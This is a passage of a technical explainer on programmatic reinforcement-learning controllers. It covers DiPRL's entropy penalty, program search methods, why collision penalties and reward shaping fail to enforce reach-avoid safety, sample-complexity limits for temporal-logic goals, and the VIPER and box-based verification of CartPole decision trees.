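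The maze program also transferred fairly well. In a larger maze with its goals moved outwards, it scored 0.16 without further training, compared with 0.28 for the neural mixer.

### What the readable part leaves out

The maze program has 14 numbers in its tests and 12 mixing weights. Each skill it calls is a network that has two hidden layers of 256 units, and 65,536 weights between those layers alone. "95% UP" means that the program multiplies the UP network's eight torques by 0.95 and adds a little of the LEFT network's output. The program doesn't show which way the Ant will then move, or whether it will stay on its feet. Qiu and Zhu trained the skills without obstacles, so it is also unknown how the skills behave against a wall.

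Verifying this controller would require propagating sets of states through all four networks and a physical model of legs striking the ground, for every step of the run. Qiu and Zhu did not attempt this. Writing the top level as a program removes the neural network that would have mixed the skills but leaves the other networks in place.

Even the readable level of the program needs checking. When the goal is straight ahead and the Ant is on the centre line, the first test is 5.08 − 0.61·x, which falls below zero at about x = 8.3, well short of the goal at x = 12. After that, the program gives most of the weight to RIGHT. Yet Qiu and Zhu describe the first branch as almost fully active all the way to the goal, and their plot shows the same. Perhaps the printed numbers come from a different run, or the code rescales its inputs.

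A related experiment shows that a robot with a correct high-level plan can still fail often when carrying it out. For three harder tasks, Qiu and Zhu divided the floor into a coarse grid and used the solver Z3 to find a route to the goal that avoided the walls. They then trained a small program for each leg of the route. The route was correct by construction on the grid, but the simulated Ant reached the goal in only 84% of runs in a U-shaped maze, 94% in a task where it had to push a block aside, and 65% where it had to push the block into a gap and walk across. These rates were still higher than those of the two other hierarchical methods they tested.

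For simpler systems, the whole controller can be readable. Qiu and Zhu's program for the underpowered car in the valley has no neural parts:

```
if 0.88 + 0.1·position + 128.1·velocity > 0 then 0.92 else −0.95
```

The program pushes the car in roughly the direction it is already rolling, which builds momentum. When the car is at rest near the bottom of the valley, the test is positive, so someone reading the program as ordinary code would expect a push of 0.92, but because of the smoothing, the blend gives about 0.35.

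### Cutting the tree down to one program

In the hand-worked example, extraction changed the cart's action sharply. Hu, Zhang and Baier found in *DiPRL* (May 2026) that such a change can ruin a controller, and that retraining doesn't always repair it. They reran Qiu and Zhu's method on the same four tasks and measured the remaining distance to the goal at each stage, this time in each task's own units. The last column shows their own method, also called DiPRL. All figures are averages over three training runs.

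| Task | Whole tree | Extracted program | After retraining | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in the cross maze | 2.79 | 6.29 | 4.43 | 1.76 |
| Ant with a random goal | 1.84 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 0.99 |
| Runner over hurdles | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Arm pushing an object | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

In the maze, the average reward fell from 363 to −506 on extraction, and retraining only brought it back to −224.

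Their explanation starts from the share of the tree that extraction throws away. Call this the discarded probability mass, m. In the cart example it is 0.4. The change in return is then

J(program) − J(tree) = E[ m · (Q_keep(s) − Q_del(s)) ] / (1 − β)

Q_keep(s) is the expected return from state s if the retained program chooses the next action and the tree chooses all later ones. Q_del(s) is the expected return if the deleted programs choose the next action instead. The average E is over the states that the extracted program visits, and β is the discount factor. So the loss depends on how much of the tree is deleted and how much better the deleted part was. The loss is small if m is close to zero or if the deleted programs would have done about as well as the retained one.

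Retraining changes only the program's numbers, so it can fail when the extracted program has too few branches. This seems to have happened in the rerun on a version of the valley task where the car can only push left, coast or push right. The three retrained programs had an average depth of 1.33 and an average score of −172, with a large spread. These figures would result if two of the programs had no test and scored the minimum of −200, while the third had one test and scored about −115.

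DiPRL tries to make m small before extraction. During training it measures how undecided the tree is about its architecture, using the entropy

H = −(p₁·log p₁ + p₂·log p₂ + …)

where p_d is the share of the program with depth d. H is zero when one program has the entire share, and largest when all have equal shares. The learner maximises return minus a penalty, α·(H − H_target). It raises α while H is above the target and lowers α when H is below, so the pressure to settle on one program starts very weak and grows as long as the tree stays undecided. The target is a tenth of the largest possible entropy. A target of zero can make the tree settle too early. In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, it cut the average score from 0.95 to 0.61.

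A low entropy guarantees a small m, and the proof is short. H is the average of −log p over the programs, weighted by their shares. No program's −log p is smaller than that of the program with the largest share, p_max, so H ≥ −log p_max. Rearranging gives p_max ≥ e^(−H), and since extraction discards everything except that program,

m = 1 − p_max ≤ 1 − e^(−H) ≤ H

With a maximum depth of six, the target entropy is 0.18, which still allows extraction to discard up to 16% of the tree. In practice, DiPRL usually ended far below its target. In the maze, its average entropy before extraction was 2.4% of the maximum, so m could be at most about 4%. For Qiu and Zhu's method, the entropy was 78.5% of the maximum, so m could be up to about 75%.

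The bound covers only the choice of architecture. Hu and colleagues also replaced the blended tests with ordinary if-then-else when they extracted the program, which Qiu and Zhu had not done. The entropy doesn't measure the effect of this replacement. On the hurdles, the tree trained by the older method had already settled on one architecture, with an entropy of 0.4% of the maximum, but its reward still fell from 250 to −849 at extraction. *DiPRL* attributes this to the hard thresholds. DiPRL's own programs did well on that task after the same replacement, but the penalty doesn't ensure this.

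The rerun also differed from the 2022 experiment in more than its hard tests. It used a different policy-gradient algorithm, and five million steps in the maze where Qiu and Zhu had used eight million. Qiu and Zhu's score of 0.10 corresponds to a remaining distance of about one unit, which is better than any figure in the maze row above, including DiPRL's. So the rerun shows that extraction can do lasting damage under these conditions, but not that it did so in the original programs.

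The maze results also show that a controller can earn more reward than another yet end farther from the goal. Before extraction, the tree earned an average reward of 363 and ended 2.79 units from the goal. DiPRL's program earned 220 but ended 1.76 units away.

### Searching without gradients

A derivation tree requires a language whose programs can be blended, and programs with loops generally can't be. For languages with loops, researchers search the programs themselves or some substitute for them.

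A system called LEAPS trains a neural network to turn programs into vectors and back again, so that nearby vectors give programs that behave alike. It then searches among these vectors, called a latent space, instead of the programs themselves. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, tested whether this makes the search easier by comparing it with hill climbing on the programs, one of the simplest search methods. Hill climbing starts with a random program and makes 250 variants, each by replacing a random part with new random code, much as the 2018 racing search did. If a variant earns more reward, the search continues from it. Otherwise, it restarts from a new random program.

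They compared the methods on ten tasks in the Karel grid world, with a budget of a million program evaluations per run. Hill climbing matched or beat the latent-space methods on every task. In one task, finding a key in the first of two rooms earns half the reward, and reaching a goal in the second earns the rest. Hill climbing averaged 0.84 on this task, while all the latent-space methods scored 0.50. On a task based on the game Snake, it scored 0.65 and the best of the others scored 0.33.

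The latent space contained programs that scored above 0.50 on the two-room task, but the searches didn't find them. To see why, Carvalho and colleagues ran hill climbing in both spaces from 10,000 random starting points per task. Hill climbing was more likely to get stuck in the latent space, at a poor program that no small change improved. Programs close together behaved about as similarly in one space as in the other, so the training had gained little even in the similarity it was meant to increase.

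Karel's tests check fixed conditions, such as whether the way ahead is clear, so they have no numbers to tune. When tests do contain numbers, local search needs a second method to set them. *Scheduling That Speaks* uses local search to change the architecture of a scheduling program and Bayesian optimisation to set the numbers in its tests, again without a neural teacher. Other recent work changes which programs the search has to consider. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) builds programs for 14 games from small expressions upwards and uses a list of known bad patterns to discard redundant ones, while *InnateCoder* (2025) uses a foundation model to supply the program pieces that define its search space.

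Loops make the search much harder, since a loop can have any body and run any number of times. In *Reward-Guided Synthesis of Intelligent Agents with Control Structures*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024) split the search into two levels. The upper level chooses a skeleton of loops with empty bodies. The lower level fills in the bodies, running unfinished programs to see which earn reward, and returns the best reward to help the upper level choose better skeletons. The lower level adds an if-statement only when the robot reaches a state unlike those in which it has used the next action before.

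Loops also give a program a simple form of memory. In the two-room task, the robot must pick up a marker in the first room and put it down in the second, but it senses the same thing next to a marker in either room. The learned program has one loop for each stage, so the loop it is running determines whether the robot picks up a marker or puts one down.

The method also learned a single program that steers the Ant through four mazes of different shapes, with a reward only for reaching the goal. In the first maze, it learned to turn left at a wall. In the second, the search added a rule for exploring to the right when the way is clear, and the program then worked in the other two without further changes. Four pretrained neural skills handled the walking, as in Qiu and Zhu's maze.

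All of these methods optimise return, and none checks a candidate program against a specification. Cui and colleagues deliberately left out such checks. Their search treats the reward as a black box and uses no counterexamples, which suits robots whose tasks have no formal specification. They count an Ant maze as solved if more than 95% of 1,000 runs reach the goal, so a program can fail up to 49 runs and still count as solving it. Carvalho and colleagues judged each candidate in their comparison by its average return from 16 start states. DiPRL's extra term makes the program more definite but no safer, and *DiPRL* warns against trusting a policy because its syntax is readable when nobody has validated its behaviour.

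Safety is included, if at all, as a penalty in the reward. In Qiu and Zhu's hurdles task, the runner gains 1,000 points for reaching the goal and loses 2 for each step in collision. A runner that hits every hurdle but reaches the goal will therefore usually score far more than one that hits none but stops short.

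## A reach-and-avoid task turned into a reward, and what is lost

Raising the collision penalty in the hurdles task from 2 points to 2,000 would stop careless runners from scoring well, but it would not guarantee that a runner avoids every collision. A simple translation of a reach-avoid specification into a reward shows why. A run ends when the system enters the goal or leaves the safe region. The system receives a reward of 100 for entering the goal, a penalty of P for leaving the safe region, and 0 on every other step.

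In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) express safety as both a property and a reward. The property requires that no reachable set ever overlaps the unsafe region. The reward becomes negative whenever the state leaves the safe region, and they claim only that this penalty makes unsafe states less likely.

### Two programs and one penalty

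Here is an invented task, for illustration only. Program S takes a short route and reaches the goal in 20 steps, but in 1 run of 1,000 it crashes at step 10. Program L takes a long route and always arrives, in 40 steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step, their average returns are

J(S) = 0.999 × 100 × 0.99²⁰ − 0.001 × P × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 81.7 − 0.0009·P

J(L) = 100 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 66.9

Only L satisfies the specification. But with a penalty P of 1,000, ten times the reward for success, S still has the higher return, 80.8, so a learner that maximises return will choose it. L has the higher return only when P exceeds about 16,400.

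That threshold depends on how often S crashes. For a small crash rate q it is roughly 16.5/q, so the rarer the crash, the larger the penalty has to be:

| Crash rate of S | Penalty above which L earns more |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,560 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 165,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 16.5 million |

No finite penalty is large enough for every possible crash rate, and a designer who knew the crash rate would need the penalty less. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, notes that a hand-set collision penalty is often hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards.

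*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends finding a reward's indifference points, where a risky option and a safe one score equally, and comparing them with the risk that people would accept. With a penalty of P = 1,000, S and L tie when S crashes in about 1 of 66 runs. A designer who picks that penalty accepts that crash rate, probably without knowing it, to save 20 steps. Knox and colleagues applied this check and two others to published rewards for driving, and most failed them.

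A very large penalty can instead make standing still the best policy. Suppose the language can express S and a program that never moves, but not L. Standing still earns zero, and S earns more than that only while P is below about 90,000. Above that, the best program stands still, so it avoids unsafe states but never reaches the goal.

Rewards that penalize each step can make crashing optimal, because a crash ends the penalties. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four states in which every step has a penalty of 1 and the unsafe state is closer than the goal. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the optimal policy goes straight there. The penalty for entering the unsafe state has to exceed 2 before the goal becomes the better choice.

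### What the average leaves out

If a task has a fixed horizon of T steps, a designer can remove the trade-off between speed and safety by giving a reward of 1 at the last step when the whole run satisfied the specification, and 0 otherwise. The average return is then βᵀ times the share of runs that succeed. L then scores higher than S without any penalty, and no controller can score higher than a correct one.

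Even so, the highest possible return would not quite be a proof, because failures from a set of start states with probability zero, such as a single point or a line across a two-dimensional start set, do not change the average. This matters little in practice. The larger problem is that the learner has to use samples to distinguish S, which succeeds in 99.9% of runs, from L, which succeeds in 100%.

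Qiu and Zhu's learner updates its program after every 50 episodes. When the current program is S, about 95% of these batches contain no crash, so nothing in them suggests that S is unsafe. Raising the penalty greatly lowers the return of the rare batches that contain a crash, but doesn't make crashes more frequent. With P = 16,400, the average return of a batch is about 82 without a crash and about −216 with one, so the learner has to estimate a small improvement from averages that can differ by about 300 between batches. Nangue Tasse and colleagues likewise list slower learning as the drawback of a large penalty.

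Testing the finished program has the same limit. If a program fails in a share q of runs, it passes n independent runs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives a 95% bound of about 3/n, which is where the earlier figure of 3 in 10,000 comes from. S has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 runs. Showing that a crash rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and no number of runs brings the bound to zero. The pole-balancing program described below has near-perfect scores but still fails in some cases.

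The 3/n bound also assumes that someone chose the program before running the tests, but program search often tests many candidates and keeps one that passes. If 1,000 candidates each have a failure rate of 3/n, about 50 of them will pass all n tests by luck, so the selected program needs a fresh set of tests.

Training can also fail in two ways unrelated to sampling. The learner can stop at a program that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere in the language. Or the language may contain no correct program, in which case training produces the best of the incorrect ones. A return that looks good, such as 81.7, doesn't show whether the language contains a safer program.

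### When a large enough penalty does work

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) offers a good reply to much of this. It proves that, under stated conditions, a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal controller safe, and that these controllers earn as much reward as any safe controller can.

Their argument separates doomed states from viable ones. Suppose the cart's motor can brake at no more than 1 m/s². A cart that is one metre from the mark and moving inwards at 2 m/s needs two metres to stop, and the buffer is only a metre and a half away. The cart has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. A state is viable if some controller can avoid failure from there forever, and doomed if none can. The proof then goes as follows:

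1. From a doomed state, failure comes within some maximum number of steps, T, whatever the controller does. The penalty is therefore certain, and discounting can shrink it only by a factor of βᵀ. As the penalty grows, the best return available from any doomed state falls without limit.
2. From a viable state, a safe controller never pays the penalty. The best safe return from there stays the same however large the penalty becomes.
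3. Past some finite penalty, every step into a doomed state is therefore worse than every step that stays among the viable ones. An optimal controller that starts in a viable state never takes such a step.

For a system that moves in discrete steps, a sufficient penalty is anything above

p* = [ r_d·(1 − βᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − β) + (r_out − r_in)/β − V_min ] / βᵀ

Here r_d is the highest reward per step in any doomed state, r_out is the highest reward for a step that does not lead to a viable state, and r_in is the lowest reward for a step that does. Each viable state has a best safe return, and V_min is the lowest of these.

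In the invented task, all of the reward lies at the goal. If motion in the task has no randomness, the formula gives a threshold of at most zero, so any penalty is enough. The figure of 16,400 is higher because it comes from comparing only two programs, which forces a trade between a crash from one start state and a faster run from another. Massiani and colleagues let the controller choose freely in every state, which avoids that trade. For example, if S crashes only from a particular thousandth of the start states, a third program can take the long route from those states and the short route from all others. It earns 81.8 on average and never crashes, so it beats S even when P = 0.

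A grammar forces it too, to some degree, because a short program uses the same few numbers everywhere. Consider another invented case, a program with a single parameter z that says how far it cuts a corner beyond the safe limit. Cutting further earns an extra 10·z on average but causes crashes from a small corner of a two-dimensional start set, whose share of the set is z². With a penalty P for each crash (ignoring discounting), the average return changes by

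10·z − P·z²

which is largest at z = 5/P. That is above zero for every finite penalty. With P = 1,000 the best program crashes from 1 start state in 40,000, and with P = 10,000 from 1 in 4 million. A larger penalty soon makes the crashes too rare to find by testing, but the optimal program still violates the specification. Massiani and colleagues leave the case of parameterised controllers open, since their proof relies on the values of viable and doomed states being independent of each other. This example shows that the theorem cannot carry over to such controllers without further conditions.

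To use the theorem, the designer also needs to know how long a doomed system can run before it fails, how much reward it can collect in that time, and how badly the best safe controller does in its worst viable state. This requires at least a rough idea of which states are viable, and Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs to their formula are often difficult to obtain. The time to failure matters most when the learner discounts heavily. If a doomed system can run for T = 100 steps before it fails, dividing by βᵀ multiplies the penalty by 2.7 when β = 0.99 and by about 38,000 when β = 0.9.

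The penalty needed for safety also depends on the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must hold a set distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the controller was rewarded only for being at rest at the target distance, any penalty above zero made the optimal controller safe. When it received a reward of 1 for being within one unit of the target distance at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because a satellite could gain reward while passing through that range on its way to a crash. When the reward was reduced for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to reach 136.

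The theorem also assumes that the system's motion has no randomness and that the time to failure has an upper bound. Many standard models have no such bound. For example, in an ideal model of a pole that has just passed the point of no return, the pole takes longer to fall the closer it is to that point, with no upper limit. Massiani and colleagues suggest that real systems fail sooner than such models predict, so a designer might reasonably assume a bound.

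Nangue Tasse and colleagues cover random systems, but their guarantee is weaker. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of failure, which may be well above zero. Their penalty is the range of possible rewards multiplied by D/C, where D is the longest expected time for any policy to end a run and C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. If random gusts caused S's crashes and S and L were the only policies, C would be 0.001, which multiplies the penalty by 1,000. Computing D and C exactly requires examining every policy, so their practical algorithm sets C to 1 and uses the gap between the highest and lowest returns the learner has predicted so far as the penalty. The penalty rises as the learner enters unsafe states, which is acceptable in a simulator.

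### Putting a limit on the average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning treats safety as a separate quantity, so that no amount of reward can buy it off. It maximises the average return subject to a budget d on the average cost:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Without discounting, if a crash has a cost of 1, J_C is the share of runs that crash. With a budget of 0.01, S is allowed and earns more than L, so the method returns S, which crashes in 1 run of 1,000. With a budget of 0.0005, S alone is too risky, but choosing between S and L by coin toss at the start of each run meets the budget exactly and earns 74.3, which is more than L earns alone. Massiani and colleagues point out that the best controllers for such problems are random in general. If the cost counts unsafe steps instead of crashes, a budget of one step per run would allow one run in 1,000 to spend 1,000 steps in the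 unsafe region.

Many constrained methods adjust a penalty during training, raising it while the cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under. Massiani and colleagues show why this can fail even at the ideal penalty. In the invented task, the ideal penalty is about 16,400, at which S and L earn the same penalised return. Every mixture of the two then earns that return too, so a learner that maximises it could settle on any of them, including S on every run, which is over budget.

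A budget of zero comes close to the original specification, since it allows no crashes except from start states with zero probability. However, the learner still estimates the cost from a finite number of runs, so it can't do better than the 3/n bound. Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave two constrained methods a budget of zero in tests where a simulated robot had to drive to a goal past hazards, and they report that earlier methods often violated the safety constraints. The evidence on whether penalties work better than constraints is mixed. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which plain penalties outperformed a leading constrained method, but the steel-rolling programs described below exceeded limits that their reward penalised.

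### Paying for progress

A learner rewarded only at the goal gets little feedback, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. Knox and colleagues found such shaping in at least 13 of 19 publications on learned driving. Examples include rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, as in the racing reward of 2018, and penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

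Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this kind of distortion. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds to each step from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = β·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal, so that moving closer generally earns a bonus and moving away incurs a charge. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs:

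F(s₀, s₁) + β·F(s₁, s₂) + … + βᵀ⁻¹·F(s_T−1, s_T) = βᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the start state, so it changes every controller's return from that state by the same amount and doesn't affect which controller is best.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse: any other kind of added reward can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the system. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs to such rewards. For example, if a learner is rewarded for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for steps away, it may do better by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal.

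This guarantee is sometimes called "safe" shaping, but Knox and colleagues warn that "safe" means only that the shaping will not harm learning. Suppose S and L both start five metres from the goal, and Φ is minus the distance to the goal, except at states that end a run, where it is zero. Shaping adds exactly 5 to each program's total, so S now earns 86.7 − 0.0009·P and L earns 71.9. L still overtakes S only when the penalty P exceeds about 16,400. Potential-based shaping may help the learner find the best program sooner, but if a program that sometimes crashes scores best under the original reward, it also scores best under the shaped one.

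### Goals that no fixed number of samples can settle

Researchers have also asked whether a better reward or learning algorithm could close the gap. They usually write the goal as a formula in linear temporal logic, which describes whole runs using operators such as "always" and "eventually". They then aim to maximise the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who knows a system's states and actions but not its transition probabilities, and who must fix a reward and a discount below 1 in advance. They prove that for the goal "eventually reach the target", no such choice works for all transition probabilities. Their four-state counterexample repeats the choice between S and L: one action usually reaches the target at once but occasionally fails for good,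 while the other is certain to reach it but may take a very long time. Whatever the reward, some transition probabilities make the first action's failures so rare and the second action so slow that the first earns the higher return. The result holds even if the reward depends on the whole history of the run, and they note that the proof adapts easily to safety goals.

This result does not apply to rewards averaged over an endless run without discounting. If every step after reaching the target earns a reward of 1, the long-run average equals the probability of reaching it. But with such objectives, an arbitrarily small error in the estimated probabilities can turn the best policy into the worst one.

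That fragility also limits what any algorithm can learn from samples. For example, suppose a machine has two modes, A and B, and must run forever without breaking. In one mode it never breaks, and in the other it breaks with probability p at each step, but the learner isn't told which is which. A machine left in the unreliable mode is certain to break eventually. But until a breakdown occurs, samples from the two modes look identical, so the learner can only guess. If p is one in a million, there is at least a 90% chance that 100,000 trial steps will include no breakdown.

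Alur and colleagues use this to prove that no algorithm can have a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee for safety goals in general. Such a guarantee would set a number of samples after which the learner almost certainly has a nearly optimal policy, based only on the size of the problem and the accuracy and confidence required. No such number exists here, because p can always be small enough that the learner needs more samples.

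Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, independently proved a more general result. A temporal-logic goal is learnable in this sense if and only if a fixed, finite number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. For all other goals, a learner that may be wrong with probability at most δ needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

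samples in their counterexamples. With δ = 0.05 and p of one in a million, this is about 2.3 million. The bound holds even if the learner can try any action in any state at will. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms and found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell, as the theorem predicts.

They list several ways around the result. A designer can fix a time limit, accept whatever accuracy the samples support, or use a less demanding version of the logic. The designer can also supply extra knowledge, such as the smallest transition probability that can occur, from which the learner can work out how long to wait before concluding that an event is impossible.

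Wang and Zhu's specifications have a time limit, so the impossibility results do not rule out learning policies for them. But the positive half of the theorem covers only systems with finitely many states and actions, which the cart is not. It also guarantees only that the learner will probably find a policy whose success rate is close to the best possible, and S would meet that standard if the tolerance were 1 in 1,000.

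The impossibility results also apply only to learners that get their information about the system from samples. Wang and Zhu's verifier uses the equations of motion, so it could prove that their pendulum stays safe indefinitely in the model, without waiting to see whether it fails.

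## A pole-balancing program with near-perfect scores and real failures

CartPole is a standard test problem in reinforcement learning in which a controller pushes a cart left or right 50 times a second to keep a pole hinged on it upright. Under the rules in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, every step earns 1 point, and an episode ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. A controller can lose points only by failing, so a learner gains nothing by taking risks. The trade-off between programs S and L therefore does not arise, and no penalty needs tuning.

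Testing a controller on sampled start states can still miss rare failures. König and colleagues examined CartPole controllers with almost perfect scores and found one that fails from about one start state in eight million. Their controllers are decision trees, which are nested if-then-else programs built from simpler parts than the cart's program. Each test compares one state variable with a threshold, and each branch ends in one fixed action.

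### Copying a network into a small tree

Some of these trees came from VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced in the same year as the first racing programs. Like the racing search, VIPER copies a neural teacher and uses DAgger to learn what the teacher would do in situations that only the copy gets into. It differs in how it treats mistakes. The racing search counted every deviation from the teacher by its size, whereas VIPER gives each state a weight that reflects how much a mistake there could cost:

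weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over the actions a

V(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s. Q(s, a) is its expected return if it takes action a first and then continues as usual. Suppose a CartPole teacher's expected return is 150 more points. If the pole is upright and still, a wrong push loses almost no points because the next push can correct it, so the weight is near zero. If the pole is about to pass the limit and a wrong push would end the episode in 5 steps, the weight is 150 − 5 = 145.

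The method then repeats these steps:

1. The current controller (the teacher in the first round, the latest tree after that) runs a few episodes.
2. The teacher labels every state in them with the action it would have taken, and VIPER adds the results to its record.
3. VIPER draws a training set from the record, picking states in proportion to their weights.
4. CART, a standard algorithm for fitting decision trees, fits a new tree to this set.

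At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in further tests.

Bastani and colleagues show why the weights matter with an example that is essentially a corridor. The largest reward lies through a side exit near the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. The teacher walks left and takes the exit. A copy that always walks left differs from the teacher only at the exit, but it earns nothing because it misses that exit. A copy that always walks right earns nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere. Ranking the two copies by number of disagreements instead of lost reward therefore favours the one that earns nothing.

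In practice, the weights made the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967. On CartPole, a tree of three nodes, one test and two leaves, was enough.

### What the first proofs covered

Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion for the real Pong, so they wrote a simplified game in which a paddle keeps a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. The solver Z3 nevertheless found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it, losing the game.

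They found two repairs by hand. One adds a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in those states, and the other makes the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the controller never loses. The proof covers games of any length because it shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, and the argument then repeats.

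The CartPole proof was much weaker. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps from any start state in the usual range, where each of the four state variables lies between −0.05 and 0.05. To make this possible, Bastani and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation, so Z3's answer is exact only for the simplified system. The proof also covered only the pole's tilt, not the cart's position.

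Ten steps last a fifth of a second. Under the standard equations, if the pole starts upright and at rest, a controller that always pushes in the same direction breaks the 12° limit at step nine. A ten-step proof therefore rules out little more than controllers that crude.

They also tried to prove that a CartPole tree is stable, meaning it brings the pole back to rest upright. The tree had a perfect score but was not stable, and neither was its teacher, because the reward only requires the pole to stay within its limits. So they trained a new tree from a different teacher, a controller computed from the equations of motion. They proved that this tree is stable from every start state whose variables are all within 0.03 of zero, again for an approximation of the equations.

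Trees seemed much easier to check than networks. Finding how far a state can shift before the action changes took under 3 seconds per state for the 769-node Pong tree. Doing the same for a network with the verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the same five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. But the two measurements used different software as well as different controllers, the kind of mismatch Kohler and colleagues objected to.

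### Moving boxes of states through a tree

To get beyond ten steps, König and colleagues compute over-approximations of the reachable set instead of handing the whole problem to a solver. They describe the states as boxes, each of which gives a range for every variable. This suits decision trees because a threshold on one variable cuts a box into two smaller boxes exactly. The verifier starts with the box of permitted start states and proceeds as follows:

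1. It cuts every box along the tree's thresholds until each piece lies within a single leaf, so that all its states get the same action.
2. It moves each piece forward one step under that action, computing the lowest and highest value that each variable can reach, and encloses the result in a new box.
3. It discards duplicates and any box that lies inside another one with the same action.
4. If a box overlaps the unsafe region, it stops and reports how many steps it has verified. Otherwise it goes back to step 1.

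All bounds round outwards, so a proof also covers the rounding errors of the computer's arithmetic.

One step is short enough to work by hand. This CartPole tree comes from Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023). In it, θ is the pole's angle in radians, with negative values to the left, and ω is its angular velocity:

```
if θ ≤ −0.014 then push left
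else if ω ≤ −0.201 then push left
else push right
```

The start box allows −0.05 to 0.05 for every variable. The second test therefore always fails at first, and only the first one cuts the box. The equations of the standard simulator, which OCaml's *package fehu* reproduces, simplify near the upright position to

new θ = θ + 0.02·ω

new ω = ω + 0.02·(15.8·θ ± 14.6), with plus for a push to the left and minus for a push to the right

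For the piece that the tree pushes right, the lowest new angular velocity is −0.05 + 0.02 × (15.8 × (−0.014) − 14.6) = −0.35, and the highest is 0.05 + 0.02 × (15.8 × 0.05 − 14.6) = −0.23. Doing the same for the other ranges gives:

| | Piece pushed left | Piece pushed right |
|---|---|---|
| Angle before | −0.050 to −0.014 | −0.014 to 0.050 |
| Angle after | −0.051 to −0.013 | −0.015 to 0.051 |
| Angular velocity before | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
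| Angular velocity after | 0.23 to 0.34 | −0.35 to −0.23 |

Neither new box is near the limit of 0.2095 radians (12°), so the verifier continues. Both boxes now straddle the first threshold. For the box on the right, both leaves it touches push left, so a verifier that checks for this can keep the box whole. Most of the box on the left gets another push to the left, but a small part with angles between −0.014 and −0.013 gets a push to the right, so the verifier has to split the box.

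More than half of that sliver contains no reachable states. A pole can only end up there if it started just left of the threshold and was already moving right, which makes its new angular velocity at least 0.29. The box also allows values from 0.23 to 0.29 because it stores the two ranges separately, without recording how they are related. From here on, the verifier also follows states that no real pole can be in.

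Zonotopes keep that link. A zonotope is a symmetric shape with straight sides, such as a slanted parallelogram, so it can represent the fact that the poles with the largest angle also move fastest. Linear equations of motion turn one zonotope into another without error. But a threshold usually cuts a zonotope into pieces that are not zonotopes, and the verifier must enclose those pieces in larger zonotopes. König and colleagues use boxes for CartPole, whose controllers switch actions often, and zonotopes for MountainCar, the underpowered car in the valley, where position and velocity are closely linked.

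The cutting also uses memory. A tree with ℓ leaves can cut a set into ℓ pieces at every step, so k steps can produce ℓᵏ pieces, as Schilling and colleagues point out. For the small tree above, the number of boxes after 200 steps could in principle have 96 digits. Real runs stay far below this because most boxes lie within one leaf. In the experience of Schilling and colleagues, the main difficulty is how often sets straddle a threshold, and the size of the tree matters less.

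They proved that the same small tree keeps the pole's tilt below 0.06 radians forever. Their verifier found that after some time every new set of angles and angular velocities lay inside sets it had already checked, so the proof has no time limit. The proof doesn't cover the cart's position, which the tree ignores, so the cart might still run off the end of the track. Their printed equation also gives the pole only a little over half the angular acceleration it has in the standard simulator, which may be a misprint.

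### Near-perfect scores without a proof

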